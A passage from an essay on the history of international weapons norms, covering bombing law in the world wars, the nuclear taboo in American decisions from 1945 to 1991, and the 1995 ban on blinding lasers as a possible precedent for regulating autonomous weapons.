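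Air raids in the First World War killed at least 1,284 people in Britain, 746 German civilians and 275 civilians in Paris. Governments still felt some need to justify the bombing. When French aircraft first bombed German factories on a large scale in 1915, France cited a German violation, pointing out that the factories were making poison gas. After a German raid on London in July 1917, the British War Cabinet came under heavy public pressure to retaliate and asked for legal advice. The advice was that no legal duty confined bombardment to fortifications, and that destroying buildings had always been a legitimate way to make a besieged town surrender.

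A Greco-German arbitration tribunal did eventually apply the rule on undefended towns. Between 1927 and 1930, it condemned Germany for bombing Salonica and Bucharest in 1916 (Guisández Gómez, 1998, *The Law of Air Warfare*). The ruling came more than a decade after the bombings, too late to affect how Germany fought the war.

A commission of jurists had meanwhile drafted the 1923 Hague Rules of Air Warfare, but no government ratified them. The rules would have banned bombing to terrorise civilians, destroy private property of no military character or injure noncombatants. They would also have replaced the test of whether a town was defended with a better one, whether the target was a military objective.

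Wilke and Doutaghi consider the draft more permissive than it looks. Attackers would have been judged by their stated intentions, and the rules left room for many civilian deaths near a military target. Some commentators wanted to exclude munitions workers from the protected group, and colonised peoples hardly figured in it. In their view, the rules helped make bombing respectable. That seems right about colonial wars, but the draft, if ratified, would still have restricted bombing in Europe more than the law of 1907 did.

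The last serious attempt at a ban came at the League of Nations disarmament conference of 1932–34. An American plan would have abolished bombers, but delegates worried that a country could convert its airliners into bombers. Britain pressed for a ban on bombing but asked for an exception for police purposes in outlying regions, meaning its colonial territories.

On 26 April 1937, during the Spanish Civil War, German and Italian aircraft bombed the Basque town of Guernica on behalf of General Franco's Nationalists. The Nationalists denied the bombing and claimed that retreating Republicans had burned the town. Their denial, like Iraq's denial that it used gas, suggests that they recognised a norm against such attacks. That norm protected civilians no better than the norm against gas did in Iraq's case. The League of Nations drew on the 1923 rules when it condemned the bombing of civilians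 in Spain and China.

### Reprisal and exception in the Second World War

On the day Germany invaded Poland in September 1939, President Roosevelt asked all sides not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities. Britain, France and Germany agreed on condition that their enemies did the same. German aircraft bombed Warsaw that month, but Germany could argue that Warsaw was a defended city under siege. It could offer the same excuse for Rotterdam, where an attack on 14 May 1940 killed more than 800 people while the two sides were negotiating the city's surrender.

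The next day the British cabinet authorised raids on oil and railway targets in the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland. In late August German bombs fell on central London, probably by mistake. Britain answered by bombing Berlin. Hitler promised to wipe out British cities in return, and the sustained bombing of London began on 7 September. In November a German raid on Coventry killed more than 500 people. A month later Britain attacked Mannheim in retaliation, aiming at the city centre.

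Each government justified these steps without having to reject the rule, saying that the enemy had broken it first or that the target was a special case. By February 1942 Britain no longer needed a particular German raid to respond to, and it ordered its bombers to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. In May 1942 the US War Department announced that the 1907 declaration "is not binding and will not be observed". American commanders later justified burning Japanese cities partly by saying that small workshops were scattered among the houses.

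Fear of retaliation did not stop this escalation, although both sides could bomb each other's cities, just as both could have used gas. The limit on bombing was much harder to see than the limit on gas, because the people being bombed had to work out whether the attackers had been aiming at a military target, and the attackers often missed. A British study in 1941 found that only about one in three of the crews who reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it. An accident could therefore look exactly like a deliberate attack on civilians. Legro's explanation also fits, since the Royal Air Force had long believed in bombing an enemy's homeland and had little reason to give Germany the benefit of the doubt.

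After the war, the Allies put submarine warfare on trial. But neither the Nuremberg nor the Tokyo tribunal ruled on the legality of air bombardment, according to legal scholar Mateusz Piątkowski in the Lieber Institute's *Air Warfare and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). He concludes that whatever legal limits existed had effectively collapsed under total war, and warns that autonomous air operations could be equally dangerous if they too go unregulated.

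### Whether the failed rules on bombing still mattered

Defenders of early regulation reply that even a failed rule can serve as a template for a later one. They can cite the League's use of the 1923 rules and the Shimoda case of 1963, brought by survivors of the atomic bombings. In that case, the Tokyo District Court treated the 1923 rules as customary law and found the attacks illegal, though it awarded no compensation. In 1977, governments adopted Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which prohibits attacks on civilians, limits attacks to military objectives and forbids those likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. Guisández Gómez finds that most of the 1923 rules already reflected custom or later became custom, and that the 1977 treaty incorporated others.

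The 1977 treaty resembles the failed 1923 draft, but it is hard to know how much the draft contributed. Lawyers in 1977 could also draw on the 1907 convention on naval bombardment, which was in force and, as Parks points out, already listed the kinds of military target that ships could attack inside a town. Weapons had also become more accurate, so air forces could accept limits that would have ruled out most of their raids in 1942. The 1923 rules probably made the new treaty easier to write. There is much less reason to think that they saved many people in the meantime, apart from whatever they contributed to the pledges of 1939, which broke down within months.

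The 1977 treaty came 78 years after the balloon ban and 54 years after the 1923 draft. In the Second World War alone, bombing killed tens of thousands of British civilians. Estimates of the deaths in Germany range from about 300,000 to 600,000, and estimates for Japan, including Hiroshima and Nagasaki, are also in the hundreds of thousands. Britain did not ratify the treaty until 1998, and the United States never has.

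## The atomic bomb: two uses in 1945 and none in war since

By August 1945 the bombing of cities was routine, and no treaty mentioned nuclear weapons. On 6 August the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima, killing 70,000 to 80,000 people immediately. Three days later it dropped another on Nagasaki, killing 35,000 to 40,000. The bomb acquired a special status only after these attacks, whereas gas had one before armies used it on a large scale.

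The most detailed evidence for a nuclear taboo comes from American decisions in four wars: the war against Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf War of 1991. In each, the United States could use nuclear weapons with little fear of nuclear retaliation. Tannenwald reasons that if only practical considerations mattered, the records should show officials discussing stockpiles, targets and the risk of a wider war. If a taboo also mattered, the records should also show officials saying that breaking it would do political damage or that using the bomb is wrong.

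### Japan in 1945 and its two precedents

Tannenwald finds hardly any moral restraint in 1945. American firebombs had killed 80,000 to 100,000 people in Tokyo in a single raid that March, and most officials saw the atomic bomb as an extension of that kind of bombing. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, later wrote that it had seemed "as legitimate as any other of the deadly explosive weapons". Officials had expected to use it on Germany, and once Germany surrendered they assumed they would use it on Japan as soon as it was ready. A few scientists and officials objected to using it without warning, but only the objectors had to justify their position. About 86 per cent of Americans surveyed shortly after the war approved of the bombings.

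On 10 August, after seeing reports and photographs from Japan, President Truman stopped further atomic bombings and told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was "too horrible".

Tannenwald points out that the Second World War left two precedents for the bomb. One was the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which air force planners drew on when they expected to drop atomic bombs on enemy cities again. The other was poison gas, which armies had used in the First World War and largely withheld in the Second. In June 1945 a group of atomic scientists suggested in the Franck report that the public might come to reject the bomb as it had rejected gas. Officials began to worry about this comparison when news of radiation deaths arrived from Japan. The War Department and General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, played down the evidence of radiation sickness,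 apparently because it made the bomb look like a poison.

Truman's early decisions also set the bomb apart. In 1946 he gave custody of it to a new civilian agency instead of the armed forces, and reserved the decision to use it for the president. The UN General Assembly's first resolution called for the elimination of atomic weapons. In 1948 a UN commission defined a new category, weapons of mass destruction, which covered atomic, radioactive, biological and lethal chemical weapons. This was a kind of grafting, since it put the bomb in the same category as gas. But Truman also began an enormous build-up of nuclear weapons and made them central to American defence, so his policies did not clearly favour either precedent.

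### Korea under Truman

China entered the Korean War in force at the end of November 1950, and American troops faced defeat. Truman and his advisers discussed atomic weapons on and off during the first year of the war. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, gave practical reasons against using them. The United States might need its small stockpile in Europe, Korea offered few useful targets, and if the bomb failed to decide the battle, it would frighten other enemies less.

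Officials also worried about opinion abroad. A State Department officer warned that the bomb had "the status of a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning", so using it would cause outrage even if it did no more damage than ordinary explosives. When Truman gave the impression at a press conference that atomic weapons were under active consideration, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, hurried to Washington. American diplomats heard complaints that the United States would use such weapons on Asians but not on Europeans.

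Tannenwald thinks these political and moral objections may have been decisive in 1950, and that they also influenced the military arguments. Officers tended to find suitable targets in Korea if they favoured atomic weapons and none if they opposed them. American forces were unprepared to carry out atomic attacks on the battlefield partly because Truman had shown little enthusiasm for preparing them. Her account is plausible, but some officers may have opposed using the bomb because they saw no good targets, which would have been a sound reason.

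Some of the evidence that moral objections restrained use of the bomb comes from memoirs, which are less reliable than documents written at the time. General Matthew Ridgway wrote in 1967 that using nuclear weapons, except in retaliation or for national survival, was "the ultimate in immorality". Yet when he took command in Korea in April 1951, he had received authority to launch an atomic strike if China mounted a major air attack from outside the country. The complaints of people who wanted to use the bomb are more convincing, because they had no reason to invent an inhibition that frustrated them. General K. D. Nichols urged its use against China, partly to show that the United States would use any weapon it had, and blamed "idealistic, moral, or other reasons" for the opposition. General James Gavin thought the United States had lacked the moral courage to hit worthwhile targets.

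### Eisenhower's attempt to make nuclear weapons ordinary

President Eisenhower took office in January 1953, wanting a quick and cheap end to the Korean War. By then the United States had about 1,200 nuclear weapons, up from 250 in 1949, including tactical weapons small enough to use on a battlefield. The National Security Council discussed using nuclear weapons in the war seven times that spring. Eisenhower insisted that they were "simply another weapon in our arsenal", and he and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the "tabu" surrounding them had to be destroyed. But Dulles admitted that the United States could not use an atomic bomb "in the present state of world opinion". Both men were speaking privately to their own advisers, so they were not trying to bluff the enemy.

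In May 1953 the council approved a plan to attack China with atomic weapons if the peace talks failed. General Collins explained that American forces would first use mustard gas to drive Chinese soldiers out of their dug-in positions, making them better targets for atomic weapons. The plan would have broken the prohibitions on both chemical and atomic weapons. A few weeks later China accepted terms for a truce. Tannenwald concedes that the outcome was partly luck, but credits the taboo with delaying a decision until the war ended.

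After the truce, the administration tried to normalize nuclear weapons, first by building them into military plans. In a policy document of October 1953, it told the armed forces to treat them "as available for use as other munitions". In December 1954 NATO decided to answer even a conventional Soviet attack with tactical nuclear weapons, and the United States shipped large numbers of them to Europe.

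The administration also tried to win over the public and the allies. Dulles attacked what he called the "false distinction" between nuclear and conventional weapons. In December 1954, during a crisis with China over the islands of Quemoy and Matsu, he told reporters that American policy would gradually include atomic weapons as conventional weapons for tactical purposes. He argued that they merely had more destructive power than earlier weapons, and noted that the Allies had already devastated German cities without them. In 1957 he wrote that new designs could largely confine the blast and radiation to chosen targets. The government also withheld information about radiation from the public and spread some pro-nuclear claims that it knew to be false.

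Dulles's campaign to persuade people to accept small, clean nuclear weapons had failed by the end of the decade. One reason was the hydrogen bomb, which was far more powerful than the bombs of 1945. Scientists had found radioactive strontium-90 in milk products and animal bones by July 1953, and the first big American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests followed in 1954 and 1955. Fallout was contaminating food during Dulles's campaign, so even people who lived nowhere near a battlefield had reason to fear nuclear weapons. Scientists, churches and protest groups publicised the danger, and many people began to think of the bomb as something like a chemical or biological weapon.

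The Soviet Union encouraged opposition to nuclear weapons because it had started with a much smaller arsenal and gained by making American weapons look illegitimate. In 1950 a communist-led peace council organised a petition against the bomb, which some 500 million people signed. America's European allies worried that any tactical nuclear war would be fought on their territory. The West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, also opposed nuclear weapons on religious grounds, an objection that Dulles said the United States could not ignore.

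Using a nuclear weapon would have been the most direct way to challenge the taboo, but by then the political consequences would have been too severe. The Joint Chiefs worried that the Korean War had set a precedent for not using nuclear weapons. Eisenhower told Dulles in 1958 that perhaps two-thirds of the world and half of American opinion opposed the administration's policy. That year the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear tests, and in 1963 they banned tests in the atmosphere.

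This history is a problem for the theory that military routine creates acceptance, which Bode and Huelss apply to autonomous weapons. NATO planned for nuclear war, and the United States built nuclear weapons into all its armed services, but the public never came to see using them as ordinary. Routine only made it normal to own them and threaten to use them. An important difference from drones is that nobody used nuclear weapons in battle after 1945, so doubters had no record of successful strikes to reassure them.

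Two later disputes tested the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. The US Atomic Energy Commission wanted to use nuclear explosions for industrial purposes, but the United States gave up the idea in 1974 amid doubts about its cost and environmental effects. Some officials feared that such explosions would make nuclear weapons more appealing. A few years later, after a public outcry, President Carter declined to build the neutron bomb, a small nuclear weapon with less blast and more radiation. Critics said it would make nuclear weapons seem more usable. Tannenwald notes that the neutron bomb was hardly more inhumane than the much larger warheads the United States already had.

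### Vietnam and the Gulf War

The United States lost the war in Vietnam without using nuclear weapons, although small ones could have destroyed ports, bridges, railways and airfields there. McGeorge Bundy, who was national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, later thought that such strikes might have killed fewer people than the war did. He also said that fear of Soviet or Chinese nuclear retaliation had little to do with the decision not to use them. The main practical danger was that the Chinese army would enter the war, though officials disagreed bitterly about how likely this was.

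Tannenwald finds much more moral conviction in Vietnam than in Korea. Johnson's secretaries of defence and state, Robert McNamara and Dean Rusk, privately opposed using nuclear weapons first, although official policy depended on threatening to do so. Rusk allowed for a possible exception if the Soviet Union overran Western Europe. In 1967 a White House aide listed seven ways to speed up the war. The last, which the aide called "virtually unthinkable", was to lay waste to part of North Vietnam with small nuclear weapons.

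In 1965 the physicist Samuel Cohen, of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the military, described some hypothetical weapons to State Department planners. In one, a nuclear explosion above the battlefield would propel metal projectiles, so that the target would suffer only conventional damage. In another, the explosion would take place in the United States. The planners opposed them all. Their opposition is hard to explain by the harm the weapons would do, but it fits Schelling's argument that "none" is the easiest limit to recognise.

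In early 1968 North Vietnamese forces besieged American marines at Khe Sanh, and General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, set up a secret group to study nuclear options. Officials in Washington quickly shut it down for fear of a leak. Rumours got out anyway, and the public outcry forced the White House to deny that it was considering nuclear weapons.

President Nixon had fewer scruples. In 1969 his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, helped draw up Operation Duck Hook, a plan for a massive attack on North Vietnam that may have included nuclear strikes on mountain passes. A separate study examined using tactical nuclear weapons on the railways from China. Nixon cancelled the operation after huge protests that October, and Kissinger later denied that the government had considered nuclear weapons in an actual crisis. Tannenwald concludes that Nixon did not think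 nuclear use was wrong but feared how others would react. That fear was clearly real, but Duck Hook also involved mining harbours, bombing dikes and invading North Vietnam, and the protesters opposed the war in general, so the case is weaker evidence of a specifically nuclear taboo than Cohen's meeting with the planners.

The 1991 war against Iraq was an easier test of the taboo because the United States and its allies could win without nuclear weapons. Still, small ones might have been useful against buried targets or troops in the desert, where few civilians would have died. President George H. W. Bush decided in December 1990 not to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if Iraq used chemical ones. He did not tell Iraq, and his secretary of state, James Baker, made deliberately ambiguous threats. When the defence secretary asked about nuclear options, General Colin Powell replied, "Let's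 not even think about nukes." John Sununu, the White House chief of staff, reportedly said, "we just don't do things like that." These officials treated the taboo as part of how their country behaved, whereas Eisenhower had seen it as an obstacle.

Tannenwald also describes how a strong prohibition on one weapon can make other kinds of destruction look acceptable by comparison. After ruling out nuclear weapons, American forces dropped fuel-air explosives, which officials compared to small nuclear blasts, and destroyed much of Iraq's electricity and water supply. Many civilians later died from disease and from a lack of food, clean water and medical care.

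### Tradition and luck

Deterrence does not explain why the United States held back in these wars. The political scientist T. V. Paul argues in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that leaders hold back largely because they fear for their country's reputation and do not want to set a precedent. He sees this restraint as a tradition, which is weaker than a taboo, since nuclear powers still prepare for nuclear war and threaten it. Scott Sagan has similarly argued that prudence explains more of the restraint than morality does.

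Tannenwald replies that officials themselves called it a taboo and felt obliged to respect it. This is persuasive for McNamara and for Bush's advisers in 1991. For Eisenhower and Nixon, "tradition" describes the evidence at least as well, because they were responding to other people's moral beliefs, which they did not share. The distinction would matter most after another nuclear strike. Nobody can know in advance whether restraint would survive one, but Sagan expects a violation to disrupt a tradition easily, while a taboo could survive if other countries condemned the violation strongly enough.

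Luck is hard to dismiss as part of the reason nuclear weapons have not been used in war since 1945. Tannenwald accepts that the taboo might never have developed if Eisenhower had been president before Truman. China happened to accept a truce before the American plan of May 1953 took effect. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2024) notes that during the Berlin crisis of 1961, advisers gave President Kennedy a four-stage plan that ended in general nuclear war.

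There have also been few such crises, so the lack of a nuclear strike in them proves less than it seems to. If ten crises had each carried a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear strike, the chance of getting through all ten without one would still have been about 35 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, and real crises are not independent of one another, but the example shows that more than eighty years without nuclear war could have included some very dangerous moments.

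But luck can help the taboo form. Tannenwald argues that repeated non-use, whatever the reason for it, turns into a habit and then an obligation. If so, the accidents of 1950–53 gave opponents of the bomb time to organise before anyone set the opposite precedent. The slow spread of nuclear weapons also helped, because only a few governments had to show restraint.

Most of this evidence comes from one democracy. Tannenwald sees signs of similar restraint in Israel's wars of 1967 and 1973 and in the Soviet war in Afghanistan. She is less sure about India and Pakistan, which have repeatedly made nuclear threats since their 1998 tests.

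### Would the public object?

Since the mid-1950s, American opinion polls have shown majorities against using nuclear weapons first. But people can answer a general question without weighing the consequences, so researchers began asking about specific wars in which not using nuclear weapons would have drawbacks.

In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) ran a survey experiment to test whether Americans' views on a nuclear strike depended on how well it would work. Support rose sharply when nuclear weapons were better than conventional ones at destroying an important target. Most opponents of a strike seemed to fear setting a precedent that might lead other countries to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. This suggests that many Americans weigh consequences, as Paul expects leaders to.

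*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) recreated Truman's choice in a modern setting. Its representative survey, from July 2015, described a war that Iran had started. In this scenario, more than 10,000 American service members had already died, and the president could either order an invasion likely to kill another 20,000 or try to end the war from the air (War on the Rocks). About 60 per cent of respondents approved of a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians. Nearly the same share approved when it would kill two million, a difference Sagan called statistically insignificant in a talk (The Harvard Crimson, 2017). Of those who supported the strike, 84 per cent held Iran's leaders morally responsible (Washington Monthly).

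Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reached a more hopeful conclusion in *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020). They repeated a question from the Iran study about destroying a city with conventional bombs, but varied the wording to bring in legal and ethical norms. They found that Americans strongly believe it is wrong to target civilians, and judged that a majority would probably oppose such an attack in a real war. The answers depended heavily on the wording. Because the question was about conventional bombs, the study is better evidence about attitudes to targeting civilians than about a nuclear taboo.

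Answers to polls about 1945 also depend on wording. In a 2015 poll cited by Mahoning Matters, 56 per cent of Americans called the atomic bombings justified. When another poll, described by War on the Rocks, offered a demonstration of the bomb as an alternative, 28.5 per cent supported dropping both bombs on Japan and 31.6 per cent preferred the demonstration. Views also differ by gender. In a June 2025 survey of 5,044 adults, 51 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women said the bombings were justified.

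American officials have long expected foreigners to object to nuclear use more than Americans would. Schwartz (2024) finds this prediction in NSC 68, an influential 1950 policy document. Survey experiments in the United States and India, described in Lawfare, cast doubt on this expectation. Respondents supported a nuclear attack by an allied or partner country at least as much as one by their own, and between 37 and 54 per cent approved of the foreign strikes. None of the targets had nuclear weapons, so respondents had less reason to fear retaliation.

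More recent research has not settled the matter. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) draws on experiments since 2019 that used variations of the Iran scenario. It concludes that people have no general approach to nuclear weapons in war, because their choices depend on context, how they think and personal quirks. It also warns against assuming that leaders would avoid nuclear use in a deep crisis. Polling discussed on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money is more encouraging. It found that troops and veterans were about as likely as other Americans to consider nuclear attacks on populated areas unlawful.

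Sagan and Valentino think public opinion is unlikely to seriously constrain a president considering nuclear weapons in wartime. Their results undermine the idea that most Americans find nuclear use unthinkable, but are a less reliable guide to a real crisis, when generals, allies and members of Congress would speak out before the public made up its mind. In the Iran experiment, the fictional Joint Chiefs gave no opinion. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) make the related criticism that such scenarios leave out real political stakes.

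Surveys of the public also cannot measure the private convictions of officials like McNamara, or how much outrage a president expects. Eisenhower and Nixon held back because they anticipated opposition from allies, officials and protesters, and a determined minority can create such opposition even when most people approve. The experiments are more worrying when a president, like Nixon, has no moral objection of his own, because if he believed the polls he would lose an important reason for restraint.

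## Blinding lasers: a ban before any battlefield use

Governments banned blinding lasers in October 1995, in a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, although there was no confirmed case of an army using one in battle. Campaigners against the lasers in the 1980s therefore had no victims to point to, unlike opponents of gas and the atomic bomb.

### Explosive bullets and expanding bullets

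The first modern ban on a weapon before its widespread use covered exploding bullets. Engineers had designed them to blow up ammunition wagons, and the early ones burst only against hard surfaces. By 1867 a newer type also exploded in soft targets, including people. Russia offered to give these bullets up if other countries did, possibly to keep its rivals from adopting them. In the 1868 St Petersburg Declaration, 19 states, nearly all European, renounced explosive projectiles under 400 grams in wars among themselves. Britain had asked to limit the ban to those wars, which left it free to use the projectiles in colonial ones. The declaration also condemned weapons that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men", a principle that later treaties repeated.

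In the 1890s Britain began making a different bullet at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, because its new rifle left small wounds that rarely killed at once. The dum-dum bullet expanded in the body instead of exploding, so it complied with the wording of the 1868 rule. Members of Parliament asked whether it broke the rule's spirit, and the government struggled to answer. At The Hague in 1899, the British delegate Sir John Ardagh argued that a "savage" would keep charging after two or three wounds. Other governments banned expanding bullets anyway, partly because they expected the ban to hurt mainly Britain. Britain accepted the ban in 1907 out of concern for its reputation.

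### From science fiction to a treaty

By the 1980s armies were using lasers to measure distances and guide weapons, and some were studying lasers that would damage eyes. According to Watts, states had rejected a Swedish proposal to ban blinding lasers when they negotiated the original convention. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland tried again at an international Red Cross conference. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), written from inside the legal division of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reports that a few states interested in the weapons opposed the proposal, and most of the others thought the weapons were science fiction.

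Sweden had no more success at the United Nations over the next two years. A 1988 US Army legal opinion, which appears in the ICRC's *United States, Memorandum of Law*, treated these failures as a sign that using lasers against people was legal. The lawyers reasoned that nobody would need a new rule if it were already illegal. A failed attempt to ban a weapon can therefore become a precedent for allowing it.

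The ICRC held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. Opponents of a ban argued that it was better to blind a soldier than to kill one, so one meeting compared blindness with other war injuries. Doctors and psychologists described permanent damage and severe depression. The closest account to a victim's testimony came from a researcher injured in a laboratory accident, who heard "a distinct popping sound" as the back of the eye exploded, according to Watts. Many officials still found it hard to accept limits on what a weapon could do to soldiers, though they readily accepted limits that protected civilians.

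In September 1994 the ICRC published an eight-page pamphlet called *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?* Its cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. Medical associations, veterans' groups and organisations for the blind joined the campaign.

The chance to negotiate a treaty came when governments called a review conference of the convention to tighten its landmine rules. Sweden pressed them to leave room for a new protocol. At a preparatory meeting in January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol on lasers, and only the United States opposed having one at all. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, said the difficulties for legitimate lasers would "outweigh any arguable humanitarian benefits" (Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*).

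That spring, Norinco, a Chinese arms company, offered a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in the Philippines. Its sales leaflet listed injuring the eyes of enemy soldiers as a major use. The US Army was about to buy the Laser Countermeasure System, which was mounted on a rifle and could blind people up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck recalls that these products ended the indifference of many ministries that had thought such weapons were far off.

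The American position changed within months. In May, Human Rights Watch (1995) published details of ten US laser weapon programmes, and in July 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry, to support a ban. On 31 August the government approved a contract for 50 prototypes of a rifle-mounted laser. The next day Perry announced that his department prohibited lasers designed to blind people permanently and would support negotiations. In *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), Human Rights Watch welcomed the change but suspected that officials had worded it so that every existing programme could continue. In October, while diplomats were still negotiating in Vienna, the Pentagon cancelled the rifle-mounted laser.

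### What Protocol IV forbids and what it leaves open

The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), known as Protocol IV, forbids using laser weapons specifically designed to permanently blind the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. The ban applies whether blinding is a weapon's only combat function or one of several. Delegates added this wording because they disagreed about what "specifically" meant. France had taken it to mean "exclusively", which would have let a government escape the ban by giving a blinding laser a second purpose. The protocol also forbids transferring these weapons to anyone, including governments that have not joined.

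The protocol defines "permanent blindness" as a seriously disabling loss of sight that cannot be corrected or reversed. It sets the threshold at vision below 20/200 with both eyes, meaning a person cannot see at 20 feet what someone with normal sight sees at 200. An eye specialist told delegates that this scale measures blur, whereas lasers destroy parts of the retina. The delegates kept the scale because some governments wanted a number for judging violations and no other internationally recognised scale existed.

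The protocol does not ban making or keeping blinding lasers. Ten states wanted a ban on production, but four objected that it would require inspections and that there was no time to negotiate them. The protocol also has no procedure for dealing with suspected violations. Lasers that temporarily dazzle people remain legal, although Doswald-Beck warns that a laser that dazzles at one distance will blind permanently at a shorter one. Armed forces may also use lasers for other purposes, even if the lasers incidentally blind someone, but must take feasible precautions, such as training.

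The largest gap concerns lasers aimed at optical equipment. A laser can disable an electronic sensor without harming its operator, but it passes through ordinary binoculars, and the lenses focus the beam on the user's eye. Because the ban protects only "unenhanced vision", a government could claim that it does not cover blinding someone who is using binoculars. Doswald-Beck replies that such blinding would be deliberate, so it could not count as incidental. That is the more sensible reading, but the text would have been stronger if it had made this explicit.

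Protocol IV took effect in July 1998. By July 2015 it had 104 parties, according to Watts, but Iran, Syria, Egypt and both Koreas were among the states that had not joined.

### Why timing matters

A campaign that starts before a weapon is used has trouble creating urgency. In 1899 Mahan objected to the gas ban because nobody could yet prove the shells inhumane, and the same objection applied to lasers in 1986. Without victims, campaigners have to create alarm by analogy, or grafting. Grafting worked well for lasers because the injury was familiar even though the weapon was new. The ICRC tied lasers to gas, which had blinded soldiers within living memory, and to the old principle against unnecessary suffering. Supporters of a ban also pointed out that many countries still executed criminals but none still blinded them as a punishment.

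A ban is also easier to agree on when governments expect the weapon to be of little use, since they give up little. But countries may also support banning a weapon that looks useful if they expect their rivals to benefit most from it, as happened with dum-dum bullets in 1899. Britain later supported limits on bombing for similar reasons.

An early rule can also help later ones, even if it fails at first. The 1868 declaration covered only one kind of bullet, yet in 1899 the chairman of the committee on expanding bullets could answer Britain by citing language Britain had already approved. This is a stronger example than the failed rules on bombing. The general claim is hard to test, because almost every law has a predecessor that looks useful in hindsight. It also has to account for cases like the American memorandum of 1988, which used earlier failures to argue against the campaign.

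Campaigners deciding when to act face a dilemma that the technology scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. People can control a technology most easily before they know what harm it does, but by the time they know, control is slow and expensive. Neil Renic proposes a way to handle this in a 2019 ICRC blog post, *Autonomous Weapons Systems*. He thinks a ban has the best chance when a battle-ready weapon seems imminent but nobody has used it, because the danger is then concrete and governments fear that the weapon will spread.

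The laser case supports this only in part. Twenty-five countries already backed a protocol in January 1995, before the Norinco laser went on sale. The biggest change afterwards was in American policy, and Doswald-Beck gives much of the credit to Human Rights Watch and members of Congress. They had a specific purchase to oppose because the weapon was imminent, but they still had to organise the opposition.

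### Restraint or lack of interest

The simplest explanation for the ban's success is that armies did not much want the weapon. Human Rights Watch estimated in 1995 that the United States had spent more than $400 million on laser weapons without fully fielding one. People who worked on the programmes described military uses that Human Rights Watch judged "very limited". On a battlefield with tanks and guided missiles, lasers would add little, and smoke and dust would weaken the beam. For smaller operations, they were still too heavy, expensive and unreliable. Human Rights Watch was campaigning for a ban and had a reason to play down the weapon's value, but Watts, a military lawyer, reaches a similar conclusion. A laser has to be pointed straight at its target, so it could reach only people whom other weapons could already reach.

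A post on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics, argues the opposite, that the lasers had "considerable military utility" and that many countries had invested in them. The American record partly supports this, since the government had opposed a ban for years and ordered new prototypes the day before Perry's announcement. It then cancelled a system it could have defended as an anti-optics weapon under the protocol's wording. That looks like restraint, and it went further than the treaty required. But giving up 50 prototypes is a small sacrifice compared with giving up a weapon an army depends on.

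The claim that nobody had used lasers against eyes before the ban also needs some qualification. Britain put a dazzling laser on warships in the early 1980s and later withdrew it. US military intelligence thought it "highly probable" that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran–Iraq war, and at least two Americans suffered laser injuries during the 1991 Gulf War. These reports do not show that anyone meant to blind people permanently. The United States sent two laser weapons, Stingray and Dazer, to the Gulf but did not use them.

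Development of related weapons continued after 1995. Human Rights Watch's *HRW Questions US Laser Programs* (1998) objected that the United States was still working on lasers intended to attack eyes, including a green dazzling laser to protect the White House from light aircraft. American forces later used dazzlers in Iraq, and in 2006 the US military law journal *The Army Lawyer* published "Lasers are Lawful Non-Lethal Weapons" by Richard Jackson and Jason Hutchinson. But *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof, 2015) found that no party had violated the protocol and no state had used permanently blinding lasers in armed conflict. Dazzlers may have helped the ban last by giving armies a legal weapon that served much the same purpose.

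### Lasers as a model for autonomous weapons

Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, written with a Harvard Law School clinic in 2015, makes the fullest case for using the laser ban as a model. It shows that governments can act on moral revulsion before a weapon has harmed anyone, and that they can ban one use of a technology without losing its other uses. Armies kept laser rangefinders, and surgeons went on to correct eyesight with lasers. Its argument about proliferation addresses the strongest militaries. Experts at the ICRC meetings predicted that rich countries would have blinding lasers to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most, after which terrorists and repressive governments would have them too. Autonomous weapons could spread in the same way if they need no rare or expensive materials.

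Crootof doubts that the comparison works. Drawing on Watts and her own earlier study, she lists twelve features that make a successful ban more likely. For example, it helps if the weapon is ineffective or easily replaced, if the prohibition is narrow, and if others can detect violations. Only one of the twelve, an active public campaign, clearly favours a ban on autonomous weapons. These weapons can react faster than people and operate where people would die, so armies have much more to lose by giving them up. They also need not cause a distinctive injury, which makes the appeal to unnecessary suffering harder to repeat. Crootof still wants new rules on them, preferably a framework treaty with separate protocols on matters such as accountability and proliferation.

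Human Rights Watch accepts that autonomous weapons are a much broader class than blinding lasers and could transform warfare, but says this makes a ban more pressing. That may be true, but it doesn't answer Crootof's point about whether powerful states would agree to one. A greater military advantage strengthens both the case for a ban and the doubt that those states would accept it.

Defining the banned weapon would also be harder. Even with lasers, Human Rights Watch admitted in 1995 that some rangefinders differed little from weapons in their technical specifications, so the distinction rested on function and intent, which an enemy cannot easily see. The laser ban has never been tested in a war in which one side badly wanted to cheat. Bans on particular technologies can also become outdated, according to a critique published by Just Security. For example, better treatments for blindness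 could weaken the claim that laser injuries are permanent.

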